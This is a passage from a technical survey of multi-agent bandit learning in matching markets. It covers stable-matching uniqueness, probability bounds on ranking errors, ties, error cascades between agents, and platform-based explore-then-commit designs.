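The protection applies only when partners leave together. If agent 1 and arm 3 leave the market above, agent 2 prefers arm 2 and agent 3 prefers arm 1, while arm 1 prefers agent 2 and arm 2 prefers agent 3. These preferences conflict as they did in the two-agent market, so there are again two stable matchings. An employer that leaves a labour platform does not normally take its worker along, so α-reducibility gives the more useful robustness, though it is a stronger assumption.

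### Uniqueness without these patterns

A market can have a unique stable matching without satisfying the α-condition, though *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* describes it as the weakest condition that guarantees one. In Roth's three-agent market, the Gale–Shapley algorithm gives the same result whichever side proposes, so there is only one stable matching. But no agent gets its first choice, so none can come first in the ordering of agents that the α-condition requires. *A Gale-Shapley View of Unique Stable Marriages* (Gokhale, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) gives another such market.

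Gutin and colleagues found an exact condition. Their procedure repeatedly deletes pairs that cannot occur in any stable matching. If an arm ranks an agent first, that agent will never end with an arm it likes less, so all such arms can come off its list, and the agent comes off theirs. The same rule applies with the roles reversed. The stable matching is unique exactly when these deletions leave everybody with one possible partner. In Roth's market they go as follows:

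1. Arm 1 ranks agent 1 first, so agent 1 never ends with arm 3, which it likes less than arm 1.
2. Arm 2 ranks agent 3 first, so agent 3 never ends with arm 3 either.
3. Agent 2 ranks arm 1 first, so arm 1 never ends with agent 3, which it likes less than agent 2.
4. Agent 3 now has only arm 2 left. Arm 2 also ranks agent 3 first, so agents 1 and 2 lose arm 2.
5. Agent 1 has only arm 1 left, and arm 1 ranks agent 1 first. Agent 2 therefore gets arm 3.

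Real markets offer some support for assuming uniqueness. Gutin and colleagues cite studies that observed unique stable matchings in the American clearing house for new doctors, Boston school choice, online dating and the Indian marriage market. These observations do not establish that the markets were α-reducible or met the α-condition, since uniqueness requires neither. Kong and Li think the assumptions behind the uniqueness results may be too strong for real applications, so they study optimal regret in markets with any preferences.

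## How estimation error reverses the order of two arms

An agent can end up with an arm worse than its stable match because its estimates put the two arms in the wrong order, which is called a ranking error. This can happen even when the agent averages its rewards correctly, if the rewards it sampled were unusually high for the worse arm or unusually low for the better one.

### The chance of a ranking error

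Suppose an employer has hired each of two workers h times. The better worker's mean reward is higher by Δ, and the employer ranks the workers by their average rewards so far. Let D be the better worker's average minus the worse worker's average. The expected value of D is Δ, and the employer makes a ranking error when D is zero or negative.

In Liu and colleagues' model, each reward has a variance of at most 1, so the average of h independent rewards has a variance of at most 1/h. The variances of the two averages add, so D has a variance of at most 2/h. The noise in D is therefore typically about √(2/h) or less, and it reverses the order when it reaches Δ in the wrong direction.

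The model also assumes that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Formally, for every number λ, the expected value of exp(λ × (reward − mean)) is at most exp(λ²/2). For D, this implies that the expected value of exp(−λD) is at most exp(λ²/h − λΔ). When D is zero or negative and λ is positive, exp(−λD) is at least 1, so

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ expected value of exp(−λD) ≤ exp(λ²/h − λΔ)

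The right-hand side is smallest at λ = hΔ/2, which gives

P(ranking error) ≤ exp(−hΔ²/4)

For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the exact value is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −Δ√(h/2). With Δ = 0.1, the two compare as follows:

| Pulls of each arm (h) | Bound | Exact value for normal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.013 |
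| 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.0008 |
| 4,000 | 0.00005 | 0.000004 |

The bound is several times higher than the exact probability that an agent ranks the two arms in the wrong order, but it falls at nearly the same rate. The exact probability is still 8% after 800 pulls in total, because an agent learns small differences slowly.

To push the bound down to a chosen probability δ, the agent needs

h = 4 log(1/δ)/Δ²

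pulls of each arm. For δ = 1%, that is about 1,840 pulls when the gap is 0.1 and about 7,370 when it is 0.05. As with UCB, halving the gap quadruples the pulls. Extra certainty is much cheaper. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number. Rewards between 0 and 1, such as correct and incorrect labels, have at most a quarter of the variance assumed here and need a quarter of the pulls.

An agent may have more experience with one arm than with the other. Hosseini, Roy and Zhang (2024), in *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work*, give the bound for h₁ pulls of one arm and h₂ of the other:

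P(ranking error) ≤ exp(−Δ²/(2(1/h₁ + 1/h₂)))

The arm with fewer pulls limits how reliably the agent can rank the two. For Δ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of reversing their order is 0.16 with 400 pulls of one arm and 4,000 of the other, but 0.004 with 2,200 pulls of each. These bounds assume that rewards do not affect how often each arm is pulled. UCB breaks this assumption because it pulls an arm less often after poor rewards. Proofs about UCB therefore use margins wide enough to hold for every possible number of pulls at once.

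### Which errors matter

With ten arms, each agent has 45 pairs to put in order, but not every mistake affects the matching. Liu and colleagues call a ranking valid if every arm it places above the agent-optimal match is truly better than that match. A valid ranking can still misorder the arms above the match or the arms below it, and it can even place a better arm below the match.

Their key lemma concerns a platform that runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm on the submitted rankings, with the agents proposing. If every agent's ranking is valid, each agent gets an arm that is truly at least as good as its agent-optimal match. The proof has three steps:

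1. The true agent-optimal matching is also stable under the submitted rankings. Suppose an agent ranks some arm above its match. Because the ranking is valid, the agent truly prefers that arm. The matching is truly stable, so the arm must have a partner that it prefers to this agent. The agent and the arm are therefore not a blocking pair under the submitted rankings either.
2. The algorithm gives each agent the arm it ranks highest among all those it could have in a matching that is stable under the submitted rankings. The true agent-optimal matching is one of these, so each agent gets either its agent-optimal match or an arm that it ranked higher.
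3. Any arm that a valid ranking places higher is truly better.

The α-reducible market from the previous section shows which errors this leaves. The arms there rank the agents by the same numbers that the agents use to rank the arms:

| | Means for arms 1, 2 and 3 | Agent-optimal match | Errors that make the ranking invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | arm 1 | arm 2 or arm 3 above arm 1 |
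| Agent 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 | arm 3 | none |
| Agent 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | arm 2 | arm 3 above arm 2 |

If agent 1 swaps arms 2 and 3, nothing changes, because it proposes to arm 1 first and arm 1 never rejects it. The same holds in any market where all rankings are valid, because no agent ends up with an arm it ranks below its match, and so no agent proposes to one. Agent 2 can't submit an invalid ranking, because no arm is worse for it than arm 3.

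If agent 3 mistakenly ranks arm 3 above arm 2, it proposes to arm 3 after arm 1 rejects it in favour of agent 1, and it stays there with a mean reward of 0.1 instead of 0.7. But an invalid ranking doesn't always lead to a worse match. If agent 1 mistakenly ranks arm 2 first, arm 2 rejects agent 1 because it prefers agent 2. Agent 1 then proposes to arm 1, and the final matching is the same as without the error. The probability of an invalid ranking is therefore only an upper bound on the probability that an agent gets a worse arm than it should.

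Only three of the nine comparisons in this market can make a ranking invalid, and the smallest gap among them is 0.5. The smallest gap in the whole market is 0.1, between the two best arms of agent 2 and also of agent 3. Ranking those pairs correctly too would take 25 times as many pulls, for no benefit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Islands of Stability* that a learner that requires complete rankings has to wait until the hardest comparison is resolved, even if it is irrelevant to the matching. But agents do not know in advance which comparisons are irrelevant, because that depends on their matches.

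The lemma protects the agents' rewards but does not guarantee a stable matching. Suppose agent 2 in Roth's three-agent market mistakenly ranks its optimal match, arm 3, first. Its ranking is still valid because it places nothing above its match. But agent 2 then never competes for the other two arms, so agents 1 and 3 each get the other's stable match, and the resulting matching is unstable.

Ranking errors can also matter less when the arms propose. In the market in the table, each arm ranks a different agent first, so each agent would receive exactly one proposal and keep it. This would produce the stable matching whatever rankings the agents submitted. Hosseini and colleagues give a similar example with two agents. They also prove more generally that, in markets that satisfy the α-condition, if the procedure finds the stable matching when the agents propose, it also finds it when the arms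 propose, whatever errors the estimates contain.

However, this protection has a drawback in a market with several stable matchings. When the arms propose, the agents get their pessimal matches even if the rankings are correct.

### The chance of an invalid ranking anywhere in the market

The lemma needs every agent's ranking to be valid, so one invalid ranking is enough to remove its guarantee, including for agents whose own rankings are correct. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the errors are not independent. For one agent, fewer than K arms are worse than its match, which gives

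P(the agent's ranking is invalid) ≤ K exp(−hΔ²/4)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the agent's match and a worse arm. Adding over all N agents gives

P(at least one ranking is invalid) ≤ NK exp(−hΔ²/4)

and Δ is now the smallest such gap for any agent. Liu and colleagues use this bound to limit regret under a platform that runs ETC.

Their paper states the bound for one agent with hΔ²/2 in the exponent, but the proof gives hΔ²/4. The 2 is a misprint, although Hosseini and colleagues repeat it in a remark. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 2,000 pulls of each arm, the misprinted bound would put the probability of ranking the arms in the wrong order at no more than 0.00009, but the exact probability for normal rewards is 0.0008.

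With ten agents and ten arms, the sum has up to 100 terms. If the smallest relevant gap is 0.1, then 2,000 pulls of each arm give a bound of 0.67, which is too loose to be useful. To lower the bound to 1%, each agent needs about 3,680 pulls of each arm, twice as many as for a single comparison. With 100 agents and 100 arms, the sum has up to 10,000 terms, but the pulls needed per arm rise only to about 5,530, because they depend on the logarithm of NK. The number of rounds grows much faster, from 36,800 with ten arms to 553,000 with a hundred, because an agent pulls only one arm per round.

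Adding up over all agents and arms ignores the structure of the market. Hosseini and colleagues narrow the sum by counting only the agent–arm pairs that could block a given matching, which are those where the arm has no partner or prefers the agent to its partner. After h pulls of every arm by every agent, the researchers bound the probability of an unstable matching by a quantity of order

E × exp(−hΔ²/8)

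where E counts these agent–arm pairs, together with the current match of each agent that has any. The 8 replaces the 4 because the proof requires each average separately to lie within Δ/2 of its mean, instead of comparing two averages directly.

The count uses the true agent-optimal matching if the agents propose and the agent-pessimal matching if the arms propose. It is never larger when the arms propose, because each arm then has its best stable partner, which leaves the fewest agents that the arm would prefer. In the three-agent market above, every arm has its first choice, so E is zero. In the worst case for proposing agents, every arm is matched with the agent it likes least, and E equals NK.

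### Ties

As the gap shrinks towards zero, the number of pulls needed grows without limit. At Δ = 0 the bound is 1 for every h. More pulls then bring the two averages closer together, but with normal rewards each arm still comes out ahead with probability 1/2.

Some ties come from the way people state their preferences. *Stable Matching with Ties* (Lin, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) mentions a system for assigning conference papers in which reviewers mark papers as "Eager", "Willing", "In a pinch" or "Not willing", so many papers inevitably get the same rating. A gap too small to detect has much the same effect as an exact tie. If an agent divides a million rounds equally between two arms whose means differ by 0.001, and rewards are normal with variance 1, it still has a 31% chance of ranking the arms wrongly. In general, gaps below about 1/√T act as ties over T rounds.

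A lone agent loses nothing by choosing either of two tied arms. In a market, its choice may decide what other agents can have. Lin and colleagues give this example, in which both arms prefer agent 1 to agent 2 and agent 2 to agent 3:

| | Mean for arm 1 | Mean for arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 |

There are fewer arms than agents here, and an agent refuses an arm that is worth 0 to it. When preferences contain ties, an agent and an arm form a blocking pair only if each strictly prefers the other to its current match. If agent 1 takes arm 2, agent 2 gets arm 1 and agent 3 gets nothing. If agent 1 takes arm 1, agent 3 gets arm 2 and agent 2 gets nothing. Both matchings are stable, but no single matching gives every agent its best stable match, so optimal stable regret can't stay low for all of them.

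One response is for the platform to use each of the two matchings half the time, so that agents 2 and 3 both earn 1/2 per round. Lin and colleagues prove that in some markets, alternating among stable matchings still leaves one agent with only 2/N of its best stable reward. If the platform may also use unstable matchings, it can guarantee every agent a share of order 1/log N. Lin and colleagues then measure regret against such a share instead of the full reward.

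A platform that adopts this weaker benchmark still has to decide how long to look for a gap before it treats two arms as tied. Suppose a method keeps optimal regret sublinear in every market whose relevant gaps are at least of order T^(−1/2+δ), where δ is between 0 and 1/2. Lin and colleagues prove that in some market with a tie, an agent's regret against its guaranteed share is then at least of order T^(1−2δ). With δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, a method that can handle gaps of 0.004 may have a regret of 63,000 in a market with a tie. Their proof compares two markets that differ only in one mean reward of the highest-priority agent. That agent has to try the arm many times to tell the markets apart, and these trials reduce the other agents' rewards.

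### An algorithm that does not have to settle ties

Many earlier methods explore until every agent has separated its arms and only then settle on a matching. If an agent has two tied arms, these methods never stop exploring, so regret can grow in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues' version of ETC still works if the platform sets h according to the smallest non-zero gap, which it has to know in advance. The estimates then put all unequal arms in the right order, and either order of two tied arms leads to a stable matching.

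Kong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Indifference*, remove this requirement with a method that never has to decide when exploration ends. As in successive elimination, an agent considers one arm worse than another once its confidence interval lies entirely below the other's. After n pulls of an arm, the interval is average ± √(6 log T/n). In every round, the platform then does the following:

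1. The arms propose to the agents in their priority orders.
2. Each agent drops any proposing arm that it already knows to be worse than another proposing arm. Among the rest, it accepts the one that it has pulled least often.
3. Rejected arms propose to the next agent in their priority orders.
4. When the proposals end, each agent pulls the arm it has accepted and updates its interval.

If two tied arms propose to the same agent, it keeps alternating between them. This does no harm, because neither choice can create a blocking pair between that agent and the other arm. If the arms are not tied, equal sampling eventually reveals which is worse, and the agent drops it.

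The regret bound follows from counting the rounds with an unstable matching. In such a round, some agent is matched to an arm even though a better arm for that agent would accept it. Since arms propose in priority order, the better arm must have proposed to this agent earlier in the round. The agent therefore chose the worse of the two arms because its estimates were not yet accurate enough to rank them correctly.

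Each interval extends one margin on either side of its average, and each average lies within one margin of the true mean. The intervals are therefore certain to separate once four margins are smaller than the gap:

4√(6 log T/n) < Δ, or n > 96 log T/Δ²

Each of the NK agent–arm pairs can cause an unstable round at most about this many times. Rounds in which an average lies outside its margin add at most 2NK, so each agent's regret is at most

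96NK log T/Δ² + 2NK

which is of order NK log T/Δ². Here Δ is the smallest non-zero gap between any two arms for any agent, so exact ties no longer make the bound infinite. Very small gaps still make it large. With five agents, five arms and Δ = 0.1, the bound is below the number of rounds only after about 3.6 million rounds.

Kong and colleagues also tested the method in randomly generated markets of this size, over 100,000 rounds and 20 runs. The method performed well throughout, while ETC did well only when its exploration suited the gap. A method by Basu and colleagues that can also handle ties had not converged by the final round.

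The guarantee compares each agent with its worst, or pessimal, stable match. Lin and colleagues object that this benchmark cannot recover the agents' optimal matches even when there are no ties. In the two-agent market with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the arms' proposals give both agents their pessimal matches from the first round on. The method has no pessimal regret, but neither agent ever tries the arm that would give it 0.9.

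## Errors that harm other agents and errors that are never corrected

A lone agent that confuses two nearly equal arms loses almost nothing, because the small gap that makes the error hard to detect is also the size of the loss. But when agents compete for the same arms, one agent's error can push another onto a much worse arm, and the second agent's loss can be large however small the first agent's gap is.

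### A small error that costs another agent a lot

Liu and colleagues show this with two agents and two arms. Both arms prefer agent 1. Their example fixes only the order of the preferences, and these mean rewards fit it:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the only stable matching, agent 1 gets arm 1 and agent 2 gets arm 2, so both have their favourite.

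Suppose a platform has each agent try each arm 100 times, then runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm once on their rankings and keeps the result. If rewards are normal with variance 1, agent 1 has a 47% chance of ranking the arms wrongly. When it does, it proposes to arm 2. Agent 2 also proposes to arm 2, is rejected and ends up with arm 1. Agent 1's mistake lowers its own average reward per round by 0.01 and agent 2's by 0.7, although agent 2 ranked both arms correctly.

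Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is about 47 for agent 1 and 3,300 for agent 2. Exploring longer hardly helps agent 2, because agent 2 loses 0.7 every time it has to try arm 1. Even with the best choice of about 1,500 trials of each arm, agent 2's regret is about 3,000. Agent 1 would lose only 100 if it took the wrong arm in every round.

The same thing happens over any number of rounds T if agent 1's gap is 1/√T or less. Even if agent 1 explores for all T rounds, it has at least a 31% chance of ranking the arms wrongly at the end. Agent 2's regret is therefore at least 0.31 × 0.7 × T, or about 0.2T, however long the platform sets exploration to last. With one agent, ETC can keep regret near T^(2/3) even when the gap is unknown, because an undetected gap adds little regret. Liu and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails in a market.

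If agent 1 ranks the arms by UCB in every round instead, it does correct its error. It always gets the arm it ranks first, so each mistake gives it another observation of the arm it overrates. But agent 2 pays while this goes on. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for a lone agent limits agent 1 to about 6 log T/Δ² rounds with arm 2. In a million rounds this gives:

| Agent 1's gap | Rounds with the wrong arm, at most | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
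|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,300 | 830 | 5,800 |
| 0.05 | 33,200 | 1,660 | 23,200 |

Halving the gap doubles the limit on agent 1's loss, as it would for a lone agent. But it quadruples the limit on agent 2's loss, because agent 2 still loses 0.7 each time agent 1 makes the mistake.

Liu and colleagues also simulated this market for 400 rounds, averaging over 100 trials. Agent 2's mean rewards were 0 and 1, agent 1's were Δ and 0, and both agents ranked the arms by UCB. They report that agent 1's regret rises as Δ shrinks, but they probably mean agent 2's, since agent 1 can't lose more than 400Δ. Another sentence in the example swaps the two arms, though the preference table is correct.

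An error like this doesn't have to hurt anyone. If agent 2's means were 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.2 for arm 2, agent 1's mistake would give agent 2 its favourite arm and an extra 0.7 per round.

### An error that costs the agent who makes it nothing

In the previous market, agent 1 at least gets the arm that it overrates. Liu and colleagues' other example removes this safeguard. It takes the two-agent market from the background, in which each agent's first choice ranks it last, and adds a third agent and a third arm:

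| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | arm 1 | arm 2 | arm 3 |
| Agent 2 | arm 2 | arm 1 | arm 3 |
| Agent 3 | arm 3 | arm 1 | arm 2 |
| Arm 1 | agent 2 | agent 3 | agent 1 |
| Arm 2 | agent 1 | agent 2 | agent 3 |
| Arm 3 | agent 3 | agent 1 | agent 2 |

If all agents submit their true rankings, each proposes to a different arm and keeps it. Agent 3 and arm 3 are each other's first choice, so they are partners in every stable matching. Agents 1 and 2 can still be matched to arms in two stable ways, as before agent 3 arrived.

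Now suppose agent 3 wrongly ranks arm 1 above arm 3. The proposals go as follows:

| Round | New proposals | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agents 1 and 3 to arm 1; agent 2 to arm 2 | arm 1 rejects agent 1 |
| 2 | agent 1 to arm 2 | arm 2 rejects agent 2 |
| 3 | agent 2 to arm 1 | arm 1 rejects agent 3 |
| 4 | agent 3 to arm 3 | none |

Agent 3 still ends with arm 3, its best arm, as it would have without the mistake. Agents 1 and 2 drop to their second choices, which are their pessimal matches. The resulting matching is stable under the true preferences, so no agent has pessimal regret, and the harm to agents 1 and 2 appears only in their optimal regret.

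Whether agent 3's error harms other agents depends on which arm it overrates. If agent 3 ranks arm 2 first and still ranks arm 3 above arm 1, arm 2 immediately rejects it in favour of agent 2, and agent 3 moves on to arm 3 without affecting the other agents.

### Why UCB does not correct it

UCB is designed to overrate arms that an agent has hardly tried. This is safe for a lone agent, because it then picks those arms and learns how good they are.

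In this market, agent 3 can overrate arm 1 forever. It proposes to arm 1 in every round, loses it to agent 2 in the third step and receives a reward from arm 3. Its count of trials for arm 1 stays the same, so the margin for arm 1 never shrinks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agent 3 never gets arm 1 again, which is exactly true if agents 1 and 2 always submit their true rankings. If they also rank by UCB, they occasionally try arm 3, and agent 3 then gets arm 1 for that round. In the paper's simulation, agents 1 and 2 have gaps of 1 between consecutive arms, while agent 3's gap between arms 3 and 1 is 0.05. By a rough calculation, agents 1 and 2 each try arm 3 about 1.5 log T times, so agent 3 gets arm 1 about 3 log T times. It needs about 600 log T trials to bring its confidence margin down to 0.05. Over 10,000 rounds, it gets about 28 trials and needs about 5,500. Both numbers grow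 in proportion to log T, so agent 3 never catches up.

In the simulation, averaged over 100 trials with normal rewards of variance 1, the optimal regret of agents 1 and 2 grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Each of them loses 1 in every round it spends with its second choice. The harm does not depend on unlucky samples, because the margin can rank arm 1 first even when agent 3's averages are already in the right order.

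ETC has a different weakness in this market. The platform never changes the matching after exploration ends, even if the final ranking is wrong. Because ETC makes agent 3 try arm 1, the ranking is wrong only by chance. With a gap of 0.05, the probability of a wrong ranking is 13% after 1,000 trials of each arm and 1% after about 4,300. Kong and Li's method for markets without a platform also puts exploration before proposals.

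Pessimal regret still has a guarantee when all agents use UCB with a platform, because in any unstable matching some agent observes an arm it overrates. Agents get no such observation from a stable matching that is bad for them.

### Which markets allow errors of this kind

Economists call a procedure "bossy" if someone can change what others get by changing their own ranking, without changing what they get themselves. *Local non-bossiness* (Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez, 2024) proves that when school admissions use the Gale–Shapley algorithm with students proposing, a student who changes her ranking but stays at the same school cannot change who else attends it. This result does not protect agents 1 and 2, because each arm takes only one agent and the harm occurs at other arms.

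Whether an error like agent 3's is possible depends on the arms' priority orders. Duque-Rosas and colleagues cite Haluk Ergin's result that, for given priority orders, the procedure is free of bossiness exactly when its matching can never be changed to make some agents better off and none worse off. When each arm takes one agent, this condition rules out any cycle in which one arm ranks agent A above B and B above C, while another arm ranks C above A. The market above has such a cycle, because arm 1 ranks the agents 2, 3, 1 and arm 2 ranks agent 1 above agent 2.

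In a serial dictatorship all priority orders are the same, so there can be no cycle. An agent whose ranking error harms others therefore also changes its own match. It then holds an arm that it overrates and receives a reward from that arm every round. This is why agent 1 could correct its error in the two-agent market at the start of this section.

Bossiness disappears in any market if the arms propose, a result that Duque-Rosas and colleagues attribute to Afacan and Dur. But in the three-agent market, having the arms propose gives agents 1 and 2 their pessimal matches from the start, so removing bossiness doesn't help them.

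A platform could also try to undo the damage afterwards. *A characterization of the von Neumann and Morgenstern stable set* (2026) describes a procedure by Kesten that looks for "interrupters". An interrupter is a proposer that an arm accepts while rejecting someone else, but later rejects too. Agent 3 is an interrupter at arm 1. The procedure removes arm 1 from agent 3's list and runs the proposals again, which gives all three agents their first choices.

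The platform observes the agents' rankings but not their rewards, so it can't distinguish repairing an error from breaking a stable matching. If agent 3 really did prefer arm 1 to arm 3, it would make the same proposals and the platform would make the same correction. Agent 3 and arm 1 would then form a blocking pair, because arm 1 prefers agent 3 to agent 1.

The number of agents that one error affects varies with the market. *Post-Match Error Mitigation for Deferred Acceptance* (2024) describes what happens when a school admits a student by mistake. Another student loses the place, applies elsewhere and may displace a third, and so on. The student who was admitted by mistake also leaves a place free at the right school, which can set off a chain of acceptances. The paper cites a result that, with n students and λn places, where λ is greater than 1, the number of schools in a chain of rejections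 grows at most in proportion to

log n × λ/(λ − 1)

The last factor is 11 if there are 10% more places than students, but only 2 if there are twice as many places as students. Spare places therefore end a chain early. This result is for random preferences, and when students' rankings are similar, a chain can easily be as long as the number of schools. The competing-bandits model allows the number of arms to equal the number of agents, so there may be no spare places.

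### Errors that spread down the priority order

Without a platform, agents can also mislead each other through the information they share. Sankararaman and colleagues study this in serial dictatorships, where an agent should avoid the arms that belong to the agents above it. Their method runs in phases, each with twice as many rounds for learning as the one before:

1. During a phase, each agent runs UCB on the arms that are open to it. A lost conflict does not change its estimates.
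2. At the end of the phase, each agent signals which arm it got most often, by causing conflicts on purpose.
3. In the next phase, each agent avoids the arms that higher-ranked agents have just signalled. All other arms are open to it.

If a high-ranked agent signals the wrong arm, those below it avoid an arm they should have and may choose one they cannot get. Sankararaman and colleagues call this a domino effect. The following market, with all arms ranking the agents 1, 2, 3, shows how it can work:

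| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The stable matching gives each agent the arm with its own number. Suppose all signals have been correct up to phase 14. In phase 15, agent 1 is still comparing its two best arms and happens to get arm 2 slightly more often than arm 1. It signals arm 2. In later phases it gets arm 1 more often again. Leaving aside occasional exploration, the other agents fare as follows:

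| Phase | Rounds | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16,384 | arms 2 and 3 open; mostly gets arm 2 when it gets an arm | only arm 3 open; gets it |
| 16 | 32,768 | arms 1 and 3 open; gets arm 3 | arms 1 and 3 open; keeps losing arm 3 to agent 2 |
| 17 | 65,536 | arms 2 and 3 open; mostly gets arm 2 when it gets an arm | only arm 2 open; keeps losing it |
| 18 | 131,072 | as in phase 17 | only arm 3 open; gets it |

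At the end of phase 15, agents 1 and 2 both signal arm 2, so agent 3 avoids only that arm in phase 16. Agent 3 then tries for arm 3, but agent 2 has moved there and outranks it. At the end of phase 16, agent 1 correctly signals arm 1, but agent 2 signals arm 3. This leaves only arm 2 for agent 3, but agent 2 returns to that arm.

Agent 3 gets almost nothing for two phases, which together last six times as long as the phase in which agent 1 made its mistake. Agent 3 loses nearly 90,000, while agent 1 loses about 80 from its rounds with arm 2 in phase 15. Agent 3's losses peak in phase 17, after agent 1 has corrected its signal.

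Agents can recover from errors because none of them drops an arm permanently. If agent 2 permanently dropped arm 2 after one wrong signal, as in successive elimination, it would lose 0.3 in every later round.

Sankararaman and colleagues prove that these cascades end with probability 1. Their argument works down the priority order:

- Agent 1 wins every conflict, so no other agent can disturb its learning. The number of rounds it spends on worse arms in a phase is very probably at most proportional to the phase number, while the length of the phase doubles each time. Its best arm must eventually be the one it gets most often.
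- Once agent 1 always signals correctly, agent 2 always has the right arms open to it. Agent 1 also visits those arms too rarely to stop agent 2 from getting its stable match most often.
- The same reasoning then applies to agent 3, and so on down to the last agent.

At each step, the probability of another wrong signal falls exponentially with the phase number. These probabilities have a finite sum, so each agent sends only finitely many wrong signals. The bound on the expected number of phases before an agent settles grows in proportion to its position in the order, so the lowest-ranked agent has the weakest guarantee.

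The proof needs very long phases when gaps are small. In the market above, agent 1's gap is 0.01, and the argument first applies in phase 28, which has about 134 million rounds. In the researchers' simulation, the agents' signals settled on their stable matches much sooner. The researchers drew random means for one market of five agents and five arms and ran it 100 times, with 13 phases, or roughly 8,500 rounds, in each run.

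### When an arm makes the error

The arms in the models so far have known their own priority orders, but in Mirfakhar and colleagues' model they have to learn them. The agents are job applicants and the arms are firms, which are initially unsure who would do the job well. In each round, an applicant interviews with at least two firms and then applies to one of them. The applicant and the firm learn something about each other from an interview, whether or not the firm hires the applicant.

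In one example, two applicants both prefer firm 1. Firm 1 prefers applicant 1, and firm 2 prefers applicant 2. The only stable matching pairs applicant 1 with firm 1 and applicant 2 with firm 2. But after misleading interviews, firm 1 ranks applicant 2 first. Both applicants apply to firm 1, which hires applicant 2, and applicant 1 goes to firm 2.

Later interviews show firm 1 that applicant 1 is better, but only applicant 2 still applies. Applicant 1 stays away because it remembers the rejection and has seen no sign that firm 1 has changed its mind. A firm that must hire whenever it has an applicant will keep hiring applicant 2, even though it now knows this is a mistake.

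The error hurts applicant 1 and both firms, since each firm gets the applicant it likes less. Applicant 2 benefits because it gets the job it could not get in a stable matching.

Mirfakhar and colleagues' remedy is to let a firm leave its post vacant for a round, which they call deferral. The firm remembers whom it has turned down in favour of somebody else since its last vacancy. If it now considers any of them better than its best current applicant, it hires nobody. In the example this works as follows:

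1. Firm 1 turns applicant 2 away and leaves the post vacant. Everyone can see the vacancy.
2. Applicant 1 applies to firm 1 again. Applicant 2 does too, because the firm did not reject it for somebody else.
3. Firm 1 hires applicant 1.
4. Applicant 2, now turned down in favour of another applicant, moves on to firm 2.

The repair leaves a post empty or an applicant without a job for a few rounds. The rule counts only rejections since the firm's last vacancy, so one old rejection does not make the firm defer repeatedly. Firms that know their preferences never need to defer under the rule. Mirfakhar and colleagues also suggest adding the rule to earlier learning methods that assume the firms' preferences are known, but their proofs cover only the algorithms in their paper.

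Deferral works because the vacancy is public. It is unnecessary with a central platform, because the platform reruns the proposals from scratch in every round and firm 1's new ranking takes effect as soon as the firm submits it.

Even when vacancies are public, an agent can miss a job it prefers and could get. In another example from Mirfakhar and colleagues, there are three applicants and three firms, and the firms know their preferences and all rank the applicants 1, 2, 3. Applicant 2 correctly ranks firm 2 first, but applicant 1 mistakenly prefers that firm and takes the job, so applicant 2 settles for firm 1. Later, new estimates lead applicant 1 to move to firm 3, and applicant 3 moves to firm 2 in the same round. Firm 2 would rather have applicant 2 than applicant 3, but its post was never vacant. If applicant 2 sees only vacancies, it has no reason to apply to firm 2 again and may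 stay at firm 1. Applicant 2 would try again if it were told that firm 2 had changed its hire, even without being told who was involved.

### Who errs, who pays and who gets the data

The four main examples differ in who makes the error, who loses by it and where the information that could correct it goes:

| Example | Who errs | Who loses | Who gets the correcting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 barely prefers arm 1 | agent 1 | almost entirely agent 2 | agent 1 under UCB; nobody once ETC has committed |
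| Agent 3 overrates arm 1 | agent 3 | agents 1 and 2 | almost nobody under UCB, because arm 1 rejects agent 3 |
| Wrong signal in a serial dictatorship | agent 1, which then misleads agent 2 | mostly agents 2 and 3 | agent 1 from its own rewards, then the others from new signals |
| Firm 1 misranks two applicants | firm 1 | applicant 1 and both firms | firm 1, but applicant 1 does not hear of it |

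An agent's regret therefore doesn't reliably show whether that agent is making mistakes. Agent 3 has no regret in the market where its mistakes harm others, and the agents with high regret there have ranked their arms correctly. Exploring more would not help those agents, because only agent 3 can learn its own value for arm 1.

More exploration by the right agent would fix that market, but it would not help firm 1, which already has the correct ranking and needs applicant 1 to apply again.

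## Learning through a platform that collects rankings

A central platform prevents conflicts, but agents can still make ranking errors because they have to learn what the arms are worth to them. Liu and colleagues began the theory of such platforms with two designs. One collects a single ranking from each agent after a period of exploration, and the other collects new rankings in every round. Both platforms have access to the arms' priority orders but not to the agents' rewards. The results below assume that agents report their estimates honestly.

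### One ranking after exploration

The first platform extends ETC to a market:

1. For hK rounds, the platform rotates the agents through the arms. Every agent moves on to the next arm in each round, so no two agents share an arm, and each agent tries each arm h times.
2. Each agent ranks the arms by their average rewards and submits the ranking.
3. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm once, with the agents proposing.
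4. Every agent keeps the arm it received for the remaining T − hK rounds.

An agent's optimal regret comes partly from exploration and partly from the risk of a bad final matching. Let S be the sum, over all arms, of the mean reward of the agent's optimal match minus the mean reward of the arm. Exploration adds exactly hS to this regret. Arms that are better than the optimal match contribute negative terms to S, so exploration can benefit some agents.

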